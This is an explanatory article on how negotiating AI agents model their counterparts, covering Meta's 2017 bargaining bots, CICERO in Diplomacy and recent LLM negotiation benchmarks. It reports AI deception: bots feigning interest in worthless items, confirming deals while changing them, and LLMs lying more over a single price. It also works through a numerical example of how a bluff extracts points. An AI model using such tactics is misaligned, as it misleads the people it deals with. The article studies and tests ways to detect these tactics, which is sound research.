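Self-play and planning together raised the bot's score against the imitation bot from 5.4 to 8.3, but did not improve its score against people. The combined version averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal with a person, but 43% of its negotiations with people ended without one. In its announcement, Facebook said its best bot matched human negotiators. That bot did slightly outscore the people it faced, but the two sides together earned 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when people faced the imitation bot.

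### What the bots knew about the other side

None of these bots kept an estimate of its counterpart's values. The network's only inputs are the number of items, the bot's own values and the words exchanged. Any information about the other side is implicit in the replies it predicts. If a person says "I need the book", the network may predict that they will refuse a deal without it, but it does not estimate that the book is worth, say, 4 points to them. A designer therefore has no estimate to inspect or correct.

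Wrong predictions about replies can make a bot too demanding. Suppose a bot can make a hard demand worth 8 points or a fair one worth 6 that the other side would certainly accept. If people accept the hard demand half the time, it averages 4 points, so the bot should make the fair one. But if the bot's simulated counterpart accepts the hard demand 90% of the time, the bot will expect an average of 7.2 points from it and choose it.

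The simulated counterpart accepted bad deals far too readily. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a dialogue in which an imitation bot valued a hat at 7 of its 10 points, yet accepted a deal that gave it only two books worth nothing to it. They attribute this to the training data, in which most negotiations end in agreement.

A bot trained through self-play can exploit this weakness by repeating a demand until the other bot gives in. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar bot trained without planning or the extra practice on human dialogues. It tended to repeat one demand word for word. Against people it averaged 2.9 points to their 1.8, and only 33% of the talks ended in a deal. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) reports less repetition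 from a bot that chose roughly what a message should achieve before choosing the words. Self-play training changed only how the bot made the first choice. The bot then repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% under the earlier method.

A tougher training partner also helped. Chawla and colleagues retrained the 2017 self-play bot and tested each of six versions on about 100 people. The standard version, trained against the imitation bot, failed to reach a deal in 20% of its talks. They then trained another selfish bot against the standard version, counting any conversation that reached 20 messages as a failure. The new bot learned to avoid walkaways without estimating anyone's values, and failed in only 10% of its talks with people. Its own score hardly changed, at 5.9 compared with 5.6, but the people's average rose from 4.7 to 6.2.

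He et al. also built a bot that did explicitly estimate how much the other side valued each item. When the two sides disagreed, the bot gave up the item for which its own value minus the other side's estimated value was lowest. The bot and the people it faced both averaged 5.2 points, and 72% of their talks ended in a deal. When people negotiated with each other, the two sides averaged 5.5 and 5.3 points, and 78% of talks ended in a deal.

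### The evidence for feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases of our models initially feigning interest in a valueless item", which the models later conceded as a compromise. They conclude that the models learned to deceive simply by trying to achieve their goals. They print only one example and don't say how many they found.

In that dialogue, a bot and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. The bot valued the hats at 5 points each and everything else at 0. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, the bot asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The bot scored 10 and the person 6.

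According to the researchers, the bot's initial interest in the books allowed it to compromise. But the bot asked for everything except the ball, without singling out the books, so this could have been just a high opening demand. The person might also have agreed to the same deal straight away, so it isn't clear that the demand gained the bot anything. The person also misstated their interests, saying that the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points.

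Whether this counts as dishonest depends on the definition used. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) cites research in which people rated deliberate misrepresentation as an inappropriate bargaining tactic. It classes untrue claims as misconduct, but not "preference hardening", which can be a legitimate tactic. By that standard, a bot that said it valued a book worth nothing to it would be misbehaving, but one that opened with a high demand probably wouldn't be.

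The 2017 design plausibly explains how a bot could come to feign interest. People in the dialogues were generally honest, so the imitation bot should rarely write a deceptive message. Planning could still select one if the simulated conversations that followed it ended with a high score. Alternatively, the network may have connected values to words only loosely and asked for worthless items by mistake. Researchers could test these explanations by counting how often each version asks for such items and checking whether it scores more when it does. If the imitation bot asks for them as often as the versions that use self-play or planning, those methods didn't cause the habit.

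Later accounts can make the finding sound more certain than it is. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, says the system had a "deceptive plan" to feign interest so it could pretend to compromise later. Its only source for this is the 2017 paper. A bot that uses rollouts looks ahead to the end of the conversation, so its simulations could include the later concession. But it starts afresh at every turn and doesn't store a plan, and the 2017 paper doesn't show the simulations behind its example.

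Yarats and Lewis did not measure feigned interest in their follow-up. In one of their dialogues, a bot valued a book at 9 points, a hat at 1 and the balls at 0. It said that the balls were worthless, but asked for the hat twice before settling for the book. Because the hat was worth a point to the bot, giving it up was an ordinary concession. They did find that bots using rollouts, and only those bots, sometimes misled in another way: they seemed to confirm a deal while changing it, for example by answering an offer of two hats with "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats".

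A lie is much easier to identify when a designer has written it into the program. *Pilot* (2020) describes an agent that won a contest for programs that negotiate with people. If someone asks what its best alternative to a deal is worth, the agent answers with 1.5 times the true value.

### One book, two hats and three balls

Feigned interest could mislead an opponent model whether or not the 2017 bots had learned it. Suppose A and B have to divide one book, two hats and three balls:

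| | Book | Each hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Value to B | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The obvious deal gives A the balls and B the rest, for scores of 6 and 10. But A says it values the book most and asks for the book and the balls. B wants the book too, so A lets B have it in return for a hat.

| Deal | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the balls | 6 | 10 |
| A gets the book and the balls (A's demand) | 6 | 6 |
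| A gets the balls and one hat (final deal) | 8 | 7 |

A seems to have made a concession, but the final deal is worth 2 points more to A than its opening demand. B gets 3 points less than in the obvious deal. The final deal is still Pareto-efficient, so checking efficiency alone wouldn't show how much B lost because of the lie.

B's opponent model makes this mistake because it takes the request at face value. Suppose B knows the rules of the game. The balls are worthless to B, so each must be worth at least 1 point to A, and A's values must add up to 10. Only eight sets of whole-number values fit:

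| Each ball | Possible values of the book and each hat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 0; 5 and 1; 3 and 2; 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 4 and 0; 2 and 1; 0 and 2 (true) |
| 3 | 1 and 0 |

If all eight are equally likely, B's average estimate is 2.9 points for the book and 1.1 for a hat. B then interprets A's statement by Luce's rule, as Konishi and colleagues do on the assumption that people speak sincerely. Under this rule, the probability that A would name the book is the book's share of A's 10 points. B's estimate rises to 4.6 points for the book and falls to 0.7 for a hat, so A appears to give up 4.6 points and get 0.7 back. B also permanently rules out A's true values, in which the book is worth nothing, because under the rule a player with no use for the book would never ask for it.

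A's offers are misleading too. An agent that compares pairs of offers would infer that A values the book above a hat, because A asked for the book first. Tunalı and colleagues' method gives the most influence to early behaviour, which here is the bluff.

A may also gain nothing from the lie even if B believes it. Suppose B follows the rule in He and colleagues' bot and is choosing between giving up the book and giving up a hat. The book scores 4 − 4.6 = −0.6 and a hat scores 3 − 0.7 = 2.3, so B gives up the book. A then has the book and the balls, worth 6, which is no more than A would have had without lying. B also has 6. For the lie to help, A needs a counterpart that would rather give up a hat than the book.

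### Checking what a counterpart says it wants

B can start by comparing A's words with its offers. A says that the book matters most but gives it up for a single hat. A hat is worth at least as much to A as the book in only two of the eight sets of values. Either A has one of those two sets, or it has made a real sacrifice. B can't tell which from the mismatch alone, but it has reason to test the claim before giving anything in return for the concession.

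This comparison is possible only when there are several issues to trade. *PieArena* (2026) reports that language models often lie more when they bargain over a single price. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 23.3% with several issues to 50.4% with one, and the rate for o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. The paper suggests that claims about costs or outside offers are hard to check when price is the only term.

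A better test is for B to let A choose either all three balls or the book and two balls. If the book is worth more to A than a ball, A should take the second package. The first package is actually worth 6 points to A and the second 4, so A would lose 2 points by continuing to feign interest in the book. If A takes the three balls, B scores 10 and can rule out four of the eight sets of values. In the remaining four, the book is worth at most 2 points to A. If A takes the book and two balls, B still scores 6. The test works only if B is prepared to honour either package. A can also refuse to choose, in which case B would learn little.

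B can also give less weight to statements that A can make without giving anything up. Suppose B treats statements as truthful half the time and random otherwise, as in the job negotiation. After A's claim, B's estimate for the book is 3.7 points instead of 4.6, and the true set of values still has a probability of 0.07. If A then chooses the three balls, the estimate falls to 1.1 and the probability of the true set rises to 0.19. Discounting therefore makes the package test more useful, because B can still recover from the lie.

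*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) gives some support for treating offers and talk differently. Its self-interested agents learned to divide items fairly by exchanging formal proposals, but not by exchanging non-binding messages. However, those agents had to invent a meaning for their messages. People already share a language and are often honest, so an agent that ignored everything they said would lose a lot of useful information.

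### Measuring how far talk misleads

A check is useful if it leaves the listener with more accurate beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure of this:

belief misalignment = (error in the listener's beliefs after the talk − error before it) / number of messages from the speaker

One can adapt the measure to the example by adding up B's errors for a book, a hat and a ball. A's claim raises the total error from 4.1 to 6.5 points, so the claim scores 2.4. If B discounts the claim, the score is 1.1.

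Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight older language models on four tasks, including the 2017 game. Another model judged about 40% of the messages in the game to be deceptive, the highest rate of the four tasks. Yet the game had the lowest average belief misalignment, a measure of how much the listener is misled, at 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that most models played the game poorly and gave literal replies.

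The 0.36 is hard to interpret on its own. The original score is negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth, but the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so a positive figure doesn't prove that listeners ended up with worse beliefs. The measure did agree better with human ratings of deception than the four alternatives, with a correlation of 0.79.

Misalignment in the game was higher when the models were told to be honest about their preferences. This was true of all seven models that have both figures, and for one small Llama model it rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Perhaps the instruction made the models say more about their preferences and get more of it wrong. The measure may also be unreliable for this game, where the listener has to infer point values instead of simple facts. In either case, an agent can't assume that its counterpart's statements are accurate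 just because the counterpart was told to be honest.

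## How CICERO predicted other players in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, misleading other players is an accepted part of play, and promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes CICERO, a Meta program that negotiated with people in ordinary English in 2022. CICERO predicts what each player will do after the negotiation, whereas Meta's 2017 bargaining bots predicted the words of a conversation and the deal at its end.

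In Diplomacy, seven players each control a country on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. An attack usually fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player, so it is hard to make progress without allies. But players must commit their units before they can see whether an ally has given the promised help. If nobody wins, each player's share of the score in the league CICERO played in is proportional to the square of their number of centres.

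### From prediction to message

CICERO works in five steps:

1. A neural network that imitates people estimates how likely each player is to give each possible set of orders. It uses the board, recent moves and the messages CICERO has seen, and learned from about 40,000 online games with dialogue.
2. A planning algorithm, piKL, adjusts these estimates. Orders that would benefit a player become more likely, and orders that would harm them become less likely.
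3. CICERO chooses the orders that do best against the adjusted predictions, with a slight preference for what a person would do.
4. A language model writes messages based on those orders and on the orders CICERO wants the recipient to give.
5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

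CICERO also has to account for private conversations, including those it can't see. If CICERO and Austria secretly plan to attack France, the prediction of France's moves shouldn't depend on that plan, because France doesn't know about it. CICERO therefore predicts each player's moves separately, using only its own conversation with that player. To allow roughly for deals the other players may have made among themselves, it then samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to those in which the orders fit together the way human players' orders tend to.

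### The planning objective

In step 2, piKL assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy, meaning a probability for every possible set of orders, that maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

- πᵢ is the player's policy, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else.
- uᵢ is the player's expected final score. A second neural network, trained by playing against itself, estimates it.
- τᵢ is the imitation network's prediction from step 1, which the researchers call the anchor policy.
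- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when πᵢ and τᵢ match and grows as they move apart.
- λ sets how strongly the player sticks to human habits. With a large λ, the prediction stays close to the anchor. With a small one, it follows the player's interests.

If the other players' policies were fixed, player i's best policy would choose each set of orders *a* with probability proportional to τᵢ(a) × exp(uᵢ(a)/λ). But the players' policies all depend on one another, so piKL updates them together over many rounds and averages the results.

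It is uncertain how closely a given player follows human habits, so CICERO treats six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3, as equally likely. Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation network, which takes the promise as input, puts the chance of an attack at only 0.10. The table shows the adjusted chance if attacking would raise or lower England's expected share of the final score by 0.02. These figures omit a further scaling of λ for how uncertain the position is.

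| λ | Attack gains England 0.02 | Attack costs England 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.0098 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Average over all six values | 0.47 | 0.04 |

CICERO would therefore rate England's promise as likely to be kept if keeping it suited England, but as only slightly more than 50% likely if England would gain by breaking it.

### Guarding against lies

This calculation is CICERO's main protection against lies. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO predicts what the sender of a message will do, given both the message and what the sender stands to gain by acting differently. It never explicitly predicts whether the message is deceptive.

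Predictions based on imitation alone are easy to manipulate with false messages. In one test position, the imitation network gave England, the country CICERO was playing, a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the network's probability for Belgium rose to 85%. The researchers suspect this happens because such thanks nearly always follow a real agreement in human games. They state that planning eliminates this weakness, but do not report the probability after planning for this position. According to the formula, the size of the correction depends on how much worse the move to Belgium would be for England.

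The protection is incomplete because the network that estimates expected scores receives the board as input but not the conversation. It can't calculate how much trust England would lose by breaking this particular promise. Only the imitation network can account for that loss.

A message can still change a great deal. In one example, CICERO is playing France and is fighting England around the English Channel. It proposes a truce, and the researchers compare three replies with the same board:

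| England's reply | CICERO's prediction | CICERO's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the Channel if CICERO's fleet also pulls back | England withdraws (85%) | Pull the fleet back and start moving armies off the coast |
| Refuses, because it doesn't trust CICERO | England attacks (about 90%) | Attack Edinburgh and keep the armies on the coast |
| Agrees, but only if CICERO's armies leave Kiel and Holland | No figure given | Pull the fleet back but keep the armies on the coast |

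In the third case, CICERO accepts the safe part of the proposal and ignores the part that would leave it exposed.

### Choosing what to say

CICERO uses a λ of only 0.003 when it chooses its own orders, so it can depart from human habits for a small gain. If people would choose one option a tenth as often as another, an expected score 0.007 higher is enough to offset the difference.

CICERO also uses its predictions to decide what to ask for. It considers the sets of orders the recipient is reasonably likely to give, picks the one that is best for itself, and proposes it in a message. Similarly, a negotiating program might choose the deal worth most to itself from those its counterpart might accept.

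The researchers labelled each human message with the orders it implied so that the language model could learn to write from a plan. Experts judged 93% of the model's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but no plan.

One of CICERO's message filters also uses these predictions. CICERO drafts eight messages and predicts how the recipient would act after reading each. If the drafts differ enough in their effect on CICERO's expected score, it discards the worst three. Experts compared messages that passed this filter with messages that failed it. When they had a preference, they chose the passing message 62% of the time, so the filter helps but often disagrees with human judgement.

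### Moves and preferences

CICERO predicts what each player will do this turn, whereas other agents estimate preferences, such as issue weights and reservation values. CICERO doesn't need to infer preferences because it assumes that every player wants a high score, which it can calculate from the board.

In the job negotiation, the employer doesn't know the employee's goals. To apply piKL there, the employer would need the employee's weights to write a formula for the employee's utility. With the true weights, (low, 3, early) is worth 0.6 to the employee and the middle settlement 0.5, so planning would raise the predicted probability that the employee chooses (low, 3, early). With mirrored weights, (low, 3, early) is worth only 0.1, so planning would shift the prediction towards the middle settlement. The employer can't use CICERO's method to work out which set of weights is right.

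Knowing a player's goal isn't enough to predict their moves in Diplomacy, since a player who wants more centres can attack in several directions. The assumption that every player wants a high score can also be wrong, because someone may care more about punishing a traitor. The imitation network might pick this up from the messages and recent moves, but the planning step would shift the prediction back towards moves that raise that player's score. CICERO doesn't learn a separate λ for each player, so it uses the same six values for someone who has kept every promise as for a habitual liar.

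### Results in the league

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 people, who didn't know they were playing against a program. Its average score was 25.8%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games.

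Bakhtin and colleagues point out that CICERO's average score of 25.8% was more than double its opponents' 12.4%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the opponents' average follows from CICERO's, with the other six players sharing the remaining 74.2%. CICERO's score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

A high score doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, but some direct evidence comes from the version of the game without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that this kind of planning predicted human moves at least as well as imitation alone and led to much better play.

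The league games also give some idea of what talking added. The researchers counted how often one player supported another's move and that move took place. This happened 2.6 times per game with CICERO's final orders and 2.1 times with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5, so CICERO coordinated better after talking but not as well as people did.

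### Removing the dialogue

The researchers also ran simulated games in which one version of CICERO faced six identical opponents, either copies of CICERO or agents that only imitated human play and conversation. An equal share among the seven players is again 14.3%.

| Version | Against six imitation agents | Against six copies of CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not reported |
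| Neither sends nor reads messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Writes messages without a plan or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Estimates scores from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |

CICERO appears to score 18 percentage points lower against the imitation agents when it sends no messages, mostly because these agents too readily cooperate with anyone who talks a lot. They have learned that people who send many friendly messages are usually allies. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the number of messages largely determined the score, and saw no effect from their content.

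Comparing silent versions of CICERO that did and didn't read messages is a better test of how dialogue helps prediction. The version that read them scored 2.9 points more, but the margins of error on the two scores were 1.2 and 1.1 points, so the difference could be chance. Against copies of itself, CICERO's score fell by 3.8 points when it neither sent nor read messages, and by 6.1 when it estimated scores from human games instead of self-play, so judging positions well helped more than dialogue did.

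### Strategy or communication

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether CICERO succeeded through strategy or communication. They first ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Depending on the game, these three used full English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres more than random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

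People then played 24 games with CICERO, filling two to four of the seven places while CICERO played the rest. CICERO won 20. Since it held 59% of the places, it would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well. For each of the seven countries, it also averaged more supply centres than people did.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded what each player planned before the talks. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted it and hadn't already planned to:

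| Sender | Recipient | Successful suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Person | CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO | Person | 10.9% |
| CICERO | CICERO | 7.0% |

CICERO was about half as persuasive as people were with each other. It was also harder to persuade, as expected of a program that checks every proposal against its own interests. This limits what we can conclude from the 180 simulated games, because messages may matter little among players who seldom act on them.

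Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO relies on its strategy. The earlier simulations broadly support this conclusion, though they suggest that dialogue has some value. Neither study measured how much worse CICERO would do against people if it couldn't read their messages, which would be the clearest test of whether conversation improved its predictions.

### Was CICERO predictable in return?

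CICERO's honesty should help other players predict its moves, because it writes messages from the orders it intends to give. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert on the CICERO team, explains that there was a good strategic reason for not lying. But CICERO can replan after making a promise, and one of its filters removes messages that would reveal too much to an enemy.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of messages between people. Yet people suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

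Both measures are unreliable. Only about half of the broken commitments that the automatic detector flagged were real. People's suspicions were even less reliable. They thought 162 messages from other people were lies, but only five were. They also knew they were playing against a program, which may have made them more suspicious. The results suggest that CICERO kept its word about its moves at least as often as people did, but people didn't treat it as trustworthy.

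CICERO could account for this mistrust only to the extent that its imitation network had learned it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Using the same estimates to detect lies

CICERO's estimates of expected scores can also help a person to spot a suspicious proposal. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, calculate three quantities:

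- Bait is how much the recipient would gain by following the proposal if the sender kept their word.
- Switch is how much the recipient would lose if they followed it and the sender broke their word.
- Edge is how much a sender who planned to break their word would gain if the recipient followed the proposal.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises help in return. Italy expects a score of 0.15 from its own plan, 0.20 if it agrees and Austria keeps its promise, and 0.08 if it agrees and Austria attacks. The bait is the 0.05 Italy would gain over its own plan if Austria kept its promise, and the switch is the 0.12 difference between a kept promise and an attack. Suppose also that Italy's agreement would raise Austria's score from 0.10 to 0.16 if Austria attacks. The edge is then 0.06, so Austria has a motive to lie.

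A classifier combines these figures with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which were lies, about 95% of the messages it flagged were lies (a precision of 0.95). A language model that judged the messages directly flagged almost half of them as deceptive. However, precision doesn't count missed lies, so a detector that flags few messages can have high precision and still miss many lies.

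### Later language models

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without CICERO's specialised training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary models play the full game, including negotiation. Even a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably complete a match, though larger models played best. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. The model outperformed CICERO using 1.5% as much training data.

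These results measure playing strength, which doesn't show how well a model predicts other players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language models in the game emphasise the final outcome over the negotiation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) measures how accurately models predict their opponents, but in simulated nuclear crises rather than Diplomacy. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next action on a numerical scale of escalation, where 175 is nuclear posturing and 850 is a strategic nuclear threat. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be.

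The models were often accurate, but sometimes badly wrong when it mattered most. On turn 40 of one crisis, Claude signalled an action at 175 and then took one at 850. An opponent who believed the signal would have been wrong by 675 points, but this would add only about 17 points to their average error over 40 turns.

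## How well language models infer a counterpart's position

Two language models that bargain with each other nearly always reach a deal, but that doesn't show that either has worked out what the other wants. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, models agreed 98.9% of the time. However, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of their negotiations, and these counted as agreements. In the job negotiation, two agents that settled every issue in the middle would always agree, but they would learn nothing about each other's weights and would miss the deal (low, 3, early).

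A good price isn't proof that a model has inferred its counterpart's position either. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models with private price limits. The model that won the largest share of the gains also had the highest deal rate. It opened with extreme demands and then conceded in measured steps. A seller can use this approach to charge buyers close to their limits without estimating those limits. Suppose it asks for 95, then 75, then 58, and each buyer accepts the first price below their limit. A buyer with a limit of 100 pays 95, one with a limit of 80 pays 75, and one with a limit of 60 pays 58.

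Results also depend on the counterpart model. Researchers can set a language model's price limit and patience in the prompt, but they can't fix how it reacts to a concession. When models bargained with copies of themselves in the supply-chain study, buyers took 70% of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models and 40% with OpenAI's. The Qwen buyers' larger share is more likely due to sellers giving in easily than to buyers reading their counterparts well, because Qwen's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. A direct test of inference has to compare a model's estimates with the counterpart's actual position, as researchers did with the competition agents.

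### Questions about finished dialogues

Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, made an early attempt at this. The "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others want, believe and intend. The researchers took 395 of the CaSiNo campsite dialogues. After each round, a model had to answer questions about three things:

- desires: each player's order of priority
- beliefs: what each player thinks the other's order is
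- intentions: what a message is meant to achieve, such as showing empathy or discovering a preference

Five graduate students wrote the reference answers for desires and beliefs. A model had to get the whole order right to score. The table compares the best model on each measure with people who took the same test:

| Measure | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 63.3% | 91.1% |
| Beliefs | 58.2% | 91.1% |
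| Intentions (F1 score) | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Desires right throughout a dialogue | 17.7% | 75.4% |
| Desires, beliefs and intentions all right at the same point | 3.7% | 43.8% |

GPT-4 was best on desires and beliefs, and Claude 2.1 on intentions. The models often named an item before the players had said enough to determine the answer. The wording of the questions also strongly affected scores. GPT-4 scored 62.8% on desires when it filled in the high, medium and low priorities in a single question, but 20.1% when it had to give them as a ranking. These models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. *XToM* (2025) has since extended the test to other languages.

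A high score on this test wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had inferred what a player really wanted, because the reference answers describe what the player has expressed so far. In one dialogue, a player says they really need food, then asks for all the firewood and only one package of food. The reference answer then ranks firewood first, although the player's assigned priorities never changed. A model that treated the request as a possible compromise and kept food first would lose the point. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is passive, since the model only reads the negotiation and never has to act on its answers.

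### A counterpart with known motives

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model negotiate against a program instead of another language model. In their test, TERMS-Bench, the two sides negotiate a single price for up to ten rounds. The program has a reservation price, a level of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The researchers know all three, and the model has to infer them.

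They also know the program's rules. When the program is the seller, it usually calculates its next price as

next price = last price − share × (last price − limit) + random noise

In each round, a neutral seller facing a buyer who hasn't conceded lowers its price by a share of the gap between its last price and its limit. That share is 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency. Without noise, a seller with a limit of 75 would ask for 100, 90 and 84 if its urgency were 1 (a share of 0.40), and 100, 97 and 94.4 if its urgency were 0. A few prices are ambiguous evidence of a seller's limit. For example, a drop from 100 to 90 also fits a limit of 50 and an urgency of 0.29.

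The counterpart's stance affects how the model should bargain. A conciliatory counterpart is more likely to accept an offer if the model has been holding firm. An aggressive one reacts badly if the model never moves, but it also exploits rapid concessions by conceding more slowly itself. The program fixes the counterpart's decision and price before GPT-5.2 writes the messages, so the wording can carry hints without changing the decision.

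The program has six patterns of behaviour, and the model isn't told which one it faces:

| Behaviour | What drives its prices | Hints in its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly its limit, urgency and stance | Accurate |
| Taciturn | Mostly its limit, urgency and stance | None |
| Expressive | Strongly affected by the model's recent moves | Accurate |
| Strategic | Strongly affected by the model's recent moves | None |
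| Stochastic | Moderately affected by recent moves, with a lot of noise | Weak and noisy |
| Adversarial | Hard bargaining, usually with an aggressive stance | Negative and pressuring |

Each of 13 language models played the same 1,800 episodes, 100 for each combination of these six behaviours with three situations: a deal is possible, a deal is possible and the counterpart is in more of a hurry, or no deal is possible.

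Almost no model agreed to a deal when none was possible. This is weak evidence that the models recognised the situation, because the program never goes past its own limit, so a model can avoid a bad deal just by respecting its own limit. Whether the model itself ended the talks is a better sign. Depending on the model, this happened in 6% to 100% of the episodes where no deal was possible.

### Belief error

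Along with each move, a model can report what it believes about the counterpart. Zhang and colleagues score these reports as

belief error = (limit error + urgency error + stance error) / 3

The limit error is the absolute difference between the estimated and true reservation price, divided by the width of the public price range. The urgency error is the absolute difference between the estimated and true urgency. For stance, the model assigns a probability to each of the three possibilities. The stance error is half the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct stance and 0 for the other two.

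Suppose prices can range from 0 to 100 and the counterpart is aggressive, with a limit of 75 and an urgency of 0.8. A model estimates the limit at 65 and the urgency at 0.5, and gives probabilities of 0.2 to conciliatory, 0.5 to neutral and 0.3 to aggressive:

- limit error: 10/100 = 0.10
- urgency error: 0.30
- stance error: (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.7²) / 2 = 0.39

The belief error is the average, 0.26.

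The next table shows this error and the negotiation results for eight of the models. The share of the gain is the model's profit divided by the distance between the two price limits, with failed talks counted as 0. The last row shows results for a simple program that closes 30% of the distance to its own limit with every offer.

| Model | Share of the gain | Deals reached when possible | Belief error |
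|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 98.2% | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 99.7% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.251 |
| Fixed 30% concession | 0.387 | 99.9% | not applicable |

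Deal rates hardly distinguish the stronger models from each other, or from a program with no information about its counterpart. Belief error is also a weak guide to profit. Across all 13 models, its correlation with share of the gain is about −0.3. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error, 0.212, but came only ninth on share of the gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error, yet it earned more than Grok and more than three times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

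Even the best score isn't very impressive. A model that gave each stance a probability of one third would have a stance error of 0.33 without learning anything. If its other two errors were 0.15 each, its belief error would be 0.21, about the same as Grok's.

Belief error also stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds for every model except perhaps GPT-4o-mini, which Zhang and colleagues don't count as a frontier system. Stance accounted for the largest part of the error. The lack of improvement may partly be a selection effect, because the later rounds include only negotiations that hadn't ended, and their counterparts may be harder to read. Still, an agent that updated its beliefs properly should normally learn something from several more prices and messages.

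Models released since these tests in May 2026 may be better at inference, but the tests don't show steady progress from one version to the next. GPT-5.5 had a lower belief error than GPT-5.4 and earned more, while Claude Opus 4.7 had about the same belief error as Opus 4.6 and earned less.

### Why informative messages cost the models money

Candid and Taciturn counterparts set their prices by the same rules and differ only in whether their messages contain hints. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic counterparts. Comparing them shows what a model gains from the hints, and every model earned less with them. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, measured as a share of the gain, and it was statistically clear for nine of the 13. (The paper's appendix gives GPT-5.5 a loss of 0.072, which falls outside this range.)

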